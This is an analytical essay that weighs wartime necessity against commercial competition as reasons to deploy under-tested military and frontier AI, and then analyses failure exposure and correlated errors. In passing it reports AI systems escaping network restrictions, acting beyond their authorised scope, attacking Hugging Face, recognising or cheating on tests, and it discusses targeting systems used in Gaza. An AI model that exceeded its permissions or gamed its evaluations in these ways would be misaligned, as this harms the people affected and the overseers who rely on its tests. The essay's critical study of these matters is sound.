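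## Wartime necessity and commercial competition as reasons to deploy early

Nobody can yet show by testing that a frontier model will behave well in use, so anyone who deploys one needs some other justification. Armies have long had one, since a country under attack may do better with a flawed weapon now than with a sound one after it has lost. Companies that build frontier models make the similar-sounding argument that if they wait, a less careful rival will deploy first.

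### The wartime argument in premises

An argument from wartime necessity for fielding a system before its assurance is complete needs five premises:

1. The danger is grave.
2. The danger is near.
3. The system reduces the danger.
4. Nothing safer is available in time.
5. The exception ends when the danger does.

The fourth premise covers how people use a system as well as which system they choose. In the Gulf War, Iraq was firing Scuds at cities and bases, and the US Army had nothing better than Patriot to stop them. That was a good reason to send Patriot, but not to run a battery for 100 hours without the brief restart that would have reset its clock.

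People easily forget the fifth premise because they don't need it on the day they make the exception. Without it, the argument would justify lowering standards permanently.

### Walzer's supreme emergency

The best-known account of how danger can suspend a moral rule is the philosopher Michael Walzer's, in *Just and Unjust Wars*. Primoratz (2011), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, explains it through Walzer's main example. In early 1942 the British government feared defeat and saw no way to prevent it while fighting by the rules. Defeat would have left most of Europe to the Nazis, who would have exterminated some peoples and forced others into something like slavery. Walzer calls such a situation a supreme emergency, a phrase he took from Churchill. He holds that a government may break a rule as basic as the ban on deliberately killing civilians only if moral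 catastrophe is imminent and it has no other hope of preventing it. *Even Dirtier Hands in War* lists a further condition, that the state is the victim of aggression.

On this view, Britain was justified in starting to bomb German cities, although Walzer also calls the bombing a crime. He thinks a leader can be right to do something wrong, and should feel guilty about it. But even in Walzer's own example, the bombing continued almost to the end of the war, long after it was obvious that Germany would not win.

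In *Terrorism, Morality, and Supreme Emergency*, the philosopher Coady (2004) attacks the exemption by asking who else could claim it. Walzer reserves it for states, but an insurgent group may also act for a people in mortal danger. In a passage that Primoratz quotes, Coady asks why the exemption should not then apply to "huge corporations" on which many livelihoods depend, or to desperate individuals. He isn't recommending these extensions. He argues that the exemption is persuasive because it is rare, and that each new claimant makes it less persuasive. Since Walzer gives no good reason to stop at states, Coady would rather allow no exemption at all.

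Stephen Nathanson, another critic whom Primoratz discusses, worries that people tend to see any urgent threat as a supreme emergency. Many Americans would have described the months after 11 September 2001 that way, though the attacks fell far short of Walzer's criterion. Supporters of the attackers probably saw American power in similar terms. The chapter *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* also considers whether the exemption is neutral, meaning that one's enemies could use it too.

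Other writers try to save the exemption by keeping it narrow. Lund's *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”* (2011) defends Walzer's doctrine as "tightly cabined". Primoratz limits it to cases where a people faces extermination or expulsion from its land, and holds that a state losing its independence is not enough. He also rejects Brian Orend's suggestion that such governments act under duress, like a person who grabs a bystander as a shield, and should be excused. Governments usually make these decisions in committees, with time to weigh the alternatives.

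Deploying a poorly tested system is a much smaller breach than bombing civilians on purpose, so it would be absurd to require a threat of extermination before an army could try a new drone. The breach still needs a real emergency to justify it, even if a less severe one. The objections apply to small exceptions as much as to large ones, perhaps more, since people guard small ones less carefully.

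### Testing weapons at the front

Ukraine can make a strong case that the first two premises apply to it, because Russia's army is already on its territory. Brave1, a technology accelerator backed by the Ukrainian government, runs a programme called "Test in Ukraine", in which foreign arms companies try out their products in combat. Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*, quotes the head of Brave1 as saying that companies don't have to wait months for testing permits and that technical and military experts give them feedback almost at once.

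Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy writing in his own name, attributes the speed to the absence of ordinary safeguards, but that seems to be only half the explanation. Feedback also comes quickly because the users are at the front, in the conditions where the weapon will have to work. The Air Force's target recognition program failed when its testers changed the sensor and the angle. A weapon that has spent a month at the front has been through many such changes, including some the enemy made deliberately. Ukraine therefore loses more than other countries by waiting, and it may get better evidence by deploying early.

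The third premise is harder to establish. A company tests a weapon because it may not work, so nobody can claim in advance that a particular product reduces the danger. The claim has to be that the programme as a whole reduces it, because the benefit from successful products outweighs the harm from failures. That is plausible, but Sullivan gives no figures that would settle it.

He objects mainly that the companies get the data while Ukrainian soldiers and civilians suffer from the failures. This describes the companies' position fairly, but Ukraine's less so. Ukrainians also suffer when they lack weapons, and the programme comes from an organisation their government supports. But the companies continue to benefit from the exception after the war, because they can still sell what they tested. A country at peace that buys such a product shouldn't assume that the emergency that excused the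 missing checks in Ukraine also excuses them at home.

### "As if we were at war"

On 9 January 2026 the US Secretary of War sent senior Pentagon leaders a memorandum on AI strategy. In it, the Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The Secretary told them to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war" and to remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification. He also set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The leading projects must report every month how fast they are deploying.

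The case for deploying early is partly reasonable, because no system is perfectly aligned and an army that waited for perfection would never deploy anything. The Secretary also wants operators to try new tools and report back within days, which is a good way to find faults. But the public text includes measures of speed and none of failures.

The phrase "as if" implies that the country was not at war in the relevant sense. The danger the memorandum describes is losing the US lead in military AI, which is much less serious than losing a war. The Secretary also expects the race for that lead to continue "for the foreseeable future". The United States began military operations in Iran seven weeks later, but the memorandum's argument is based on a race for military AI dominance, not on those operations.

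The sentence about imperfect alignment also compares the wrong quantities. It sets the whole risk of being slow against the whole risk of misalignment, when an official deciding whether to deploy a system usually needs to know whether *another month* of testing is worth its cost. Suppose that a system's undiscovered faults would cause 10 units of harm on average, and that each month of testing halves this. If each month of delay costs c units, then the total expected harm after t months of testing is

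ct + 10 × (1/2)ᵗ.

Suppose also that delay costs 1 unit a month in peace, when the army can manage without the system, and 6 in war:

| Months of testing | Total expected harm in peace | Total expected harm in war |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 6 | 11 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 14.5 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 19.25 |
| 4 | 4.63 | 24.63 |

The army should deploy at once in war but test for three months in peace. Even in peace, a year's delay would cause 12 units of harm, more than the 10 units from the faults, so the Secretary's sentence could be true in peacetime and three months of testing would still be worthwhile. An official who used the wartime column in peacetime would accept 10 units of harm instead of 4.25.

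The numbers are invented, and the assumption that testing removes much of the expected harm is doubtful for frontier models. If a month of testing removed only a tenth of that harm, because the model recognised most of the tests, a month's delay in peacetime would lose 1 unit and save 1, so waiting would gain nothing. The army would have to decide whether to deploy the model at all, or only where failure does little damage, and that decision does depend on the total risks. The Secretary's comparison therefore makes most sense for models that testing can't improve, and these are also the models for which limits on use are most important.

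An opponent could reason the same way he does. If Chinese planners also concluded that slowness was the greater risk, each side would cut its testing because of the other, and neither would necessarily gain a lead. Part of the expected benefit would disappear, while the extra accidents would remain. His reasoning could still be correct, since a country can be right to deploy early when its rival does.

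### Whether preparation can wait for war

Defenders of the Pentagon's policy could reply that the second premise is too strict for an army. If a force needs three years to turn a new model into something its staff can use well, and expects six months' warning of a war, it has to begin at least two and a half years before the warning comes. If it waits for the warning, it will be too late to train crews, collect data or find out what the system does badly.

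This is a good argument, and the Patriot case supports it, since Patriot crews went to war in 2003 after years of reduced training. Sullivan adds that whether any plan works depends partly on the opponent's choices, so commanders have reason to prepare for the worst case.

But preparation includes testing, and the delay from testing does the least harm before a war, when an army can still do without the system. In the table, peacetime is the case in which three months of testing is worth the delay. The need to prepare is therefore a reason to start early, but not to treat tests as obstacles. Before the loss of the Tornado, the Army had years of peace in which to act on what its own exercises had shown about friend-or-foe identification.

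A stronger version of the reply is that some faults appear only in real use, so early use is a form of preparation. This argument is especially strong for frontier models, which may recognise when they are being tested. It supports early use where mistakes do little harm and somebody looks for them, such as drafting routine documents. The Secretary's plans go much further. One of his seven leading projects would develop AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Commanders can't justify using AI in an attack on the grounds that they might learn from its mistakes.

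### The careful company's argument

The commercial argument is strongest when a safety-minded company makes it. Under Anthropic's original policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company defined capability levels and the protections each would require, and committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put those protections in place before reaching the next level. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge. "Tying [ourselves] to the mast", as a board member put it, according to Semafor, no longer seemed wise. PC Gamer reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

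Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the full reasoning. The public faces the combined risk from all developers, so a company can lower its own risk to nothing and still leave the world in danger. If careful companies paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful ones would also lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. In place of the old pledge, Anthropic promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, some with outside review, and to delay highly capable models in two situations. (By "highly capable" it means roughly a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.)

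- If Anthropic has clear evidence that it leads and no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make such an argument for their own models, it will delay until its protections are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic does not promise to delay when a careless rival is close behind. It gave that situation as its reason for rewriting its policy, and admitted in the same document that the situation had "not yet arisen". Version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, still had an appendix on competitors.

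In April 2025, OpenAI published a similar clause, under which it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause at the time. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework that contains the clause.

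How much the overall risk rises depends on the kind of harm. A criminal who can already use a rival's unprotected model gains little from a second one. But each misaligned model is a new source of danger, even if a rival has already deployed one. The clause therefore makes more sense for misuse by outsiders than for misalignment.

The claim that a careful leader lowers total risk has a similar weakness, which a little arithmetic brings out. Suppose a careful company's model has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless company's model a 6 per cent chance. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 6 per cent. If its release *replaces* the careless one, because customers and investors no longer want the other model, the risk falls to 2 per cent. But if both companies release, and the two risks are independent, the risk is

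1 − (0.98 × 0.94) = 7.9%.

The careful company makes the world safer only if its release prevents the careless one often enough. With d as the probability that it does, going ahead is better than staying out when

2d + 7.9(1 − d) < 6,

or when d is greater than about 32 per cent. If the competition also makes the careless company hurry, and its risk rises to 8 per cent when both release, d has to exceed about 49 per cent. Anthropic could add that its presence at the frontier improves safety research and regulation for everyone, which would lower the threshold. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the argument could be correct, but a company that relies on it has an obvious interest in estimating d generously.

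Set against the five premises, the company does best on gravity. If the catastrophes it fears are possible, they could be worse than losing a war. It does worse on the rest:

- *Nearness.* A rival is always close in a competitive market, but a close rival is not the same thing as a close catastrophe.
- *Reducing the danger.* Patriot was supposed to hit the missiles. A company's model does nothing directly about a rival's model, so it can only help through effects on customers, research and rules.
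- *Safer alternatives.* A binding rule for all companies would remove the reason to hurry. In an essay of January 2026 that Lockwood quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called legislation "the only solution" to the way the commercial race draws attention from these risks.
- *An end.* The company's exception lasts as long as the competition, and its own releases help to keep the competition going.

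The last point most clearly separates companies from a state under attack. Ukraine did not create the danger it faces, while every frontier company is part of the competition that other companies face. Coady mentioned corporations to show how far the exemption might spread if states could have it. Primoratz thinks corporations may be in a different position from peoples, because a people provides the framework for its members' whole lives. Neither was discussing AI, but a company that invokes necessity on behalf of humanity makes a claim that most governments would hesitate to make, and nobody has authorized it to do so.

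### What the companies did in 2026

If competition really left companies no choice, the leading ones should not have slowed down by themselves in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both did.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards. Later that month, after a model in training had got around network restrictions, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. The halt lasted 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's account. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had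 not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, OpenAI presented the pause and the withheld model as part of an effort to pace its development.

Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown in September. In a second essay, published on 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to work such as alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay of at least six weeks, in a paragraph reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is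 Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He called the delay very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

These decisions are evidence against the simplest commercial argument, that a company which waits will lose, but they are weaker evidence against Anthropic's version. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead, and an 11-day halt about an eighth. A company can give up part of its lead for safety and still be ahead, and Anthropic promises something close to that in its policy. Nobody has yet seen a leading company accept a delay that it expected would end its lead.

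The pauses were also narrower than the headlines suggested. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and two more models in November. The company delayed a training run that outsiders can't see and whose original starting date they never knew. The commentary accepts that something was probably delayed, because Anthropic had mentioned a postponement of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. The prospectus also warned investors that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors. Anthropic's share price rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

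OpenAI's shelved release is better evidence of restraint because the company gave up a product it had meant to sell. But its customers could still use the earlier Astra, so they had less reason to leave.

Outsiders may be able to check such decisions better in future. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November that four organisations, including METR, would examine the company's models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside. These assessments could show the public whether a pause achieved anything, but wouldn't by themselves show whether a competitor was about to overtake, which a rival clause depends on.

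Anthropic and OpenAI are both now asking for rules that would bind all developers. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and that Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* describes OpenAI's 30 November call for shared thresholds at which developers would have to prove their safeguards, so that careful companies would not suffer commercially. It also reports OpenAI's statement that it would rather give up superintelligence than risk losing control of the future.

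For now, a company could fairly say it can't count on such a rule. The Associated Press reported in late September that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. His stance makes the fourth premise more plausible for companies than it would be under a government that wanted to regulate. But it doesn't make an unverifiable model any safer to release, and it gives companies a reason to keep asking for regulation and to pause when they can.

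### Who pays for mistakes, and who learns of them

So far, wartime necessity is a stronger reason to deploy early than commercial competition, because an army facing a near and grave danger can meet premises that a company with a close rival can't. Sullivan's argument favours commerce instead, because it concerns how well each institution discovers its mistakes.

Sullivan starts from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's view that AI is a "normal" technology that will spread gradually, as electricity did, because institutions are cautious and new systems are expensive to integrate. Narayanan and Kapoor treat military AI as an exception. Sullivan tries to explain why, and he finds that three things that ordinarily slow adoption are weaker in armed forces.

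One difference between hospitals and armies is their incentive to adopt new tools. A hospital hesitates to replace a method that works, and its doctors may face a lawsuit if an untested tool harms a patient. An army gains from even a small advantage over its enemy. The Pentagon's memorandum strengthens the military's incentive by requiring a funding review for exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI. Sullivan sees no equivalent in the private sector, where companies decide separately when to adopt a technology.

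The losses from deploying early often fall on somebody else. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. If some of these investments fail, taxpayers pay. On the battlefield, civilians may die. Sullivan reports that AI tools helped Israeli forces increase the number of targets they identified in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day, which would be a 730-fold increase if kept up for a year. The law of war prohibits strikes whose expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage, but it applies this test to each strike separately. Total civilian deaths could therefore rise enormously even if every target were lawful and the software made no mistakes.

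Secrecy is the obstacle to learning from mistakes that matters most for the wartime argument. A judge may notice when a chatbot invents a legal citation, but after an air strike the attacker may never learn who was in the building, and commanders are under pressure to report success. Sullivan cites military research in which misidentification accounted for about half of all incidents of civilian harm between 2007 and 2012. Classification keeps the data from outside researchers, and legal doctrines such as the state secrets privilege can keep failures out of court.

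All this bears on the third premise, that the system reduces the danger. Only information about results can confirm it, and that information is worst during war. An emergency can thus give an army a better reason to take risks while making it less likely to notice when those risks aren't reducing the danger.

Sullivan's contrast between armed forces and companies is too favourable to the companies that build frontier models. Most of his examples are failures that a customer or a judge can see, such as a discriminatory hiring tool, but when a model cheats on a test, there may be no injured customer to complain. Some of the harm from these companies' mistakes also falls on others, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. And armed forces are sometimes more open than he suggests. Government bodies published detailed accounts of what caused the Dhahran and Tornado failures, while the origin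 of the OpenAI agents' behaviour is still not public.

An army also has some choice in how much it learns in wartime. The Israelis were under attack from the same missiles as the Americans, and they still attached the data recorders that American commanders had refused.

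## How many people are exposed, and how failures multiply

Patriot guarded a few bases and cities, while more than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, so it seems obvious that frontier models operate on a larger scale. But "scale" runs together four quantities that can move in different directions:

- the number of people exposed to a system;
- how often each of them uses it or comes within its reach;
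- the harm that one failure does;
- the correlation between failures, meaning how far they tend to happen together.

The average harm to expect depends on how many people are exposed, how often they are exposed, how often the system fails, and how much harm each failure does. Correlation between failures doesn't change that average, but it determines whether the harm comes steadily in small amounts or all at once.

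### Expected harm from a weapon and from an assistant

The harm to expect from a system in a year is

uses × failure rate × harm per failure.

Suppose an army fires a weapon 1,000 times a year, 1 per cent of the shots hit the wrong target, and each of those errors kills two people. The expected harm is 20 deaths a year. ChatGPT, by comparison, has over 1.2 billion weekly users, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in ITHome's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). If each user sends 20 messages a week, that is about 1.25 trillion uses a year.

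| | Uses a year | Failure rate | Harm per failure | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 2 deaths | 20 deaths |
| Assistant, mild errors | 1.25 trillion | 1 in 100 | 5 minutes lost | about 119,000 years of users' time |
| Assistant, fatal errors | 1.25 trillion | 1 in 62 billion | 1 death | 20 deaths |

Apart from the number of users, these figures are invented. The time lost to mild errors adds up to nearly 1,500 eighty-year lives. On these figures, the assistant does far more harm than the weapon only if enough lost minutes can outweigh a death, which many people would deny. Each user loses 52 minutes a year and probably saves more than that by using the assistant.

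The last row is more worrying. It gives the rate of fatal errors at which the assistant would kill as many people as the weapon, one in 62 billion messages. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 187 billion clean test messages to show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is lower. The army would need 300 clean shots to show that its weapon fails less than 1 per cent of the time. So even if an assistant is much safer than the weapon, its developer can't establish this by testing before release.

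An assistant's errors can also be serious. The Decoder's *More than five percent of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about health* reports that 40 million Americans ask ChatGPT medical questions every day. Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* describes a study in which OpenAI's health product underestimated the urgency of more than half the scenarios that physicians thought required emergency care. The study tested written scenarios at one point in time, so it doesn't show how many real patients stayed at home when they shouldn't have.

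The estimate of deaths per weapon failure is no more reliable. The two Patriot errors of 2003 killed three people, an average of 1.5 per error. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, a US warship with the Aegis air defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 civilians. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) notes that investigators found the system had performed as designed and that operators had misread ambiguous signals under stress. Including that incident raises the average from 1.5 deaths to about 98, so an average over so few incidents predicts very little.

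The failure rate depends on what one counts as a use. In 2003 Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft during about 41,000 coalition flights, or about one per 20,500 flights, which is the rate a pilot would care about. But it engaged only nine ballistic missiles, so two of its 11 engagements were mistakes. A crew deciding whether to trust the computer would care about that rate.

### Signs of distress among ChatGPT's users

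The best public figures on how many vulnerable people an assistant reaches come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). In October 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, the company estimated what share of them showed certain signs in a given week:

| Sign in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | People, out of 1.2 billion |
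|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The last column assumes that the shares have stayed the same, though OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially. One person can show several signs, so adding the rows would count some people more than once.

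These figures measure exposure, not harm caused. Many of these people would have been in distress without ChatGPT, and some conversations may have helped them. Platformer points out that 12.6 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That figure isn't directly comparable, because it covers a year instead of a week and thoughts instead of planning. But it shows that any product with this many users will reach many people in crisis.

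The estimates are also sensitive to small errors in detection. Suppose 700 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a filter catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 0.1 per cent of everybody else. For every million users, it flags 630 people correctly and 999 wrongly. The flagged users would then make up 0.16 per cent of the total, more than twice the true share of 0.07 per cent. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and says it has to tolerate some false positives.

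Estimating harm from exposure requires knowing how often ChatGPT replies badly and what difference the reply makes. OpenAI has some evidence on how often it replies badly. On a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI's automated grading rated 91 per cent of the updated GPT-5's responses acceptable, compared with 77 per cent before the update. "Acceptable" is a somewhat uncertain standard, because the clinicians OpenAI consulted agreed with each other on only 71 to 77 per cent of responses. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that newer models followed OpenAI's policies in roughly 99 per cent of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm.

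There is much less evidence on how much difference a chatbot's reply makes. The Wall Street Journal counted at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting linked to long ChatGPT conversations in 2025, according to Digital Trends, which cautions that these links don't establish cause. The count could be too high, because some of these people might have acted the same way without a chatbot, or too low, because nobody may have looked at the conversations in other cases.

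Growth in use makes it harder to limit the number of failures. ChatGPT's weekly users increased by half between October 2025 and late 2026. TechWeb's *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that people send about 50 per cent more messages a day six months after signing up. If average use per person also rose by half, total uses would be 2.25 times as high, and the failure rate would have to fall by 56 per cent to keep the number of failures constant. OpenAI estimated that its October update reduced unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65 per cent, which would be slightly more than enough to offset that growth.

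### Targeting systems in Gaza

Military AI can expose many people to harm, as Israel's targeting systems in Gaza do. Systems like Patriot expose fewer because they fire rarely and mostly at other armed forces. The Conversation describes three of the Israeli systems, based on reports by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972. Habsora, or the Gospel, identifies buildings and facilities to bomb. Lavender marks people as suspected militants, and Where's Daddy? alerts the military when a marked person returns home, often to his family.

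Sullivan reports an increase from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, which can outweigh any likely gain in accuracy. If human analysts got 10 per cent of their targets wrong and the new systems only 1 per cent, the number of wrong targets would still rise from 5 a year to 365.

The reported error rate for Lavender is 10 per cent. Nover's *Israel’s lethal AI* reports that anonymous Israeli intelligence officials said the program identified 37,000 potential targets. These figures imply that it wrongly marked about 3,700 people. They don't show how many of those people Israel attacked, though the reports mention strikes on "thousands" of targets.

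The 10 per cent figure also calls for caution because it depends on how one defines a militant. The original article, in an extract published by Longreads (2024), refers to "what are regarded as 'errors'" and says that the system occasionally marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups. A stricter definition would count more of these people as errors and give a higher rate. Sullivan calls the systems' actual performance "unknown and hotly debated".

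The Israeli military disputes that the software chose whom to kill. It says the output is only advisory and people make the key decisions, while +972's sources describe a "rubber stamp" that could take as little as 20 seconds (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). Both accounts could be true, because an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name still formally makes the decision. At that speed, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks.

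Under a rule reported in Fortune (2024), the military accepted the deaths of as many as 15 or 20 bystanders for each junior militant. This rule may matter more than the error rate. If the military struck ten people whom Lavender had marked, one of them wrongly, and each strike killed 15 bystanders, the strikes would kill 151 people besides the nine militants: 150 bystanders and the man marked by mistake. A perfect classifier would prevent the mistaken strike and save 16 of the 151, about a tenth. The other 135 would still die in the strikes on correctly marked militants.

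The rule comes from anonymous sources too, and 15 is a reported limit, not an average. But the share of deaths that a perfect classifier would prevent stays close to a tenth for any large number of bystanders, provided that mistaken strikes kill about as many people as correct ones. If the reports are roughly right, brittleness explains only a small part of the harm. Most of it comes from the number of strikes and the number of bystander deaths commanders would accept, and better software testing would change neither.

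Fortune reports that nearly 15,000 Palestinians died in the first six weeks of the war. Outsiders can't tell how many died in strikes that these systems proposed, but the death toll is too high to assume that narrow military systems expose few people.

### Failures that happen together

Suppose an army has 1,000 drones, and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing on a mission. If the failures are independent, the average number is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, and the standard deviation, a measure of the usual distance from the average, is

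√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.

Suppose an army sends 1,000 drones on each mission, and each drone has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing. The army will usually lose between 4 and 16 drones per mission, with an average of 10. Now suppose that all the drones run the same software and fail under the same conditions, which arise on 1 per cent of missions. The average loss is still 10, but the army loses all 1,000 drones on those missions and none on the rest.

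Most real cases lie somewhere in between. If ρ is the correlation between any two drones' failures, n the number of drones and p the chance that each fails, the standard deviation is

√(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

| Correlation between failures | Average number lost | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10.4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.5 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 more than triples the standard deviation. This matters because harm often grows faster than the number of failures. An army that can carry on after losing 10 drones may lose a battle if it loses 1,000. A good record is also less reassuring for the correlated fleet. If its drones all fail together on 1 per cent of missions, it has an even chance of completing 69 missions without a loss, whereas the independent fleet's failure rate would almost certainly be apparent from the first mission.

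A fleet that shares one classifier has the same weakness as a million businesses that share one frontier model. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measures this weakness as the smallest number of different attacks that can fool a chosen share of a pool of models, divided by the number of models. For 1,000 copies of one classifier, a single attack using a cardboard box might fool them all, giving a value of 1/1,000. If fooling all 1,000 models required a different attack for each, the value would be 1.

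In one experiment, researchers trained 20 different digit classifiers on labels from the same "teacher" model. Afterwards, they needed noticeably fewer attacks to fool 85 per cent of the pool, although attacks on individual models succeeded about as often as before. Testing each model separately would not have revealed the change. The researchers found a similar loss of diversity in language models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 or Claude Opus 4.6.

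### Whether different models fail differently

Using models from several companies protects an organisation less than one would hope, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

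Researchers often express such overlap as an effective number of independent opinions,

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten language models that judged other systems' answers. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on the same model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters, and as a group they were no more accurate than one agent. A commander who consults ten copies of a model therefore gets little independent confirmation.

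Some of these figures exaggerate the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, where an error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). By that measure, two perfect forecasters who both give a coin toss a 50 per cent chance of heads make identical errors. Jo (2026) argues more generally in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any claim of excessive agreement depends on how much agreement one expects. The 33 per cent in Kim and colleagues' comparison has the same weakness, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models.

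Hiring is the best-studied case of many institutions relying on one system. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) reports that over 60 per cent of Fortune 100 companies and 8 of the 10 largest US federal agencies used the same service to screen CVs. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants independently, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 per cent, of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20 per cent got none. If all the firms used the same model with the same job description, 75 per cent would get none.

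In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that critics overstate the harm of many firms using the same algorithm. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, 10 will be jobless however many algorithms the firms use, because an applicant whom one firm ranks second may get the next firm's job. They add that bias may be easier to find and remove when every firm uses one algorithm. But they accept that varied algorithms bring in more information. Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that a shared algorithm can make the firms' decisions worse overall even if it is more accurate for each firm alone.

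Their defence works for hiring because when one applicant is rejected, another gets the job. Most safety failures have no such offsetting gain. When every air defence battery misses the same missile, nobody the batteries protect is better off. Their point about detection does carry over, since engineers who find a fault in shared software can correct every copy.

Frontier models differ from a fleet of drones in how many kinds of tasks one fault can affect, and how quickly. A faulty launcher detector misses launchers, but a fault in a frontier model can affect a hospital, a bank and an army at once. TechWeb reports that over 2 million businesses use OpenAI's models. A company that hosts its model can also change it for everyone on the same day, as OpenAI did with the overly agreeable GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025. Patriot's clock error was present in many batteries, but its size in each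 one depended on how long that battery had been running.

The range of tasks also gives some protection, because 2 million businesses give the model different instructions and data, and few inputs would cause failures at all of them. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) found that decision-makers who shared training data reliably failed the same people. When they shared a general-purpose model instead, the results were mixed and depended on how each had adapted it.

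### Who bears the risk

Two systems with the same expected harm can differ in who is harmed, whether those people agreed to the risk, and what they can do afterwards.

| Who bears the risk | Consent | Legal remedy | Chance that errors become public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | To military service, seldom to a particular system | Limited | Fair, when an official inquiry follows |
| Civilians near a target | None | Very little in practice | Low |
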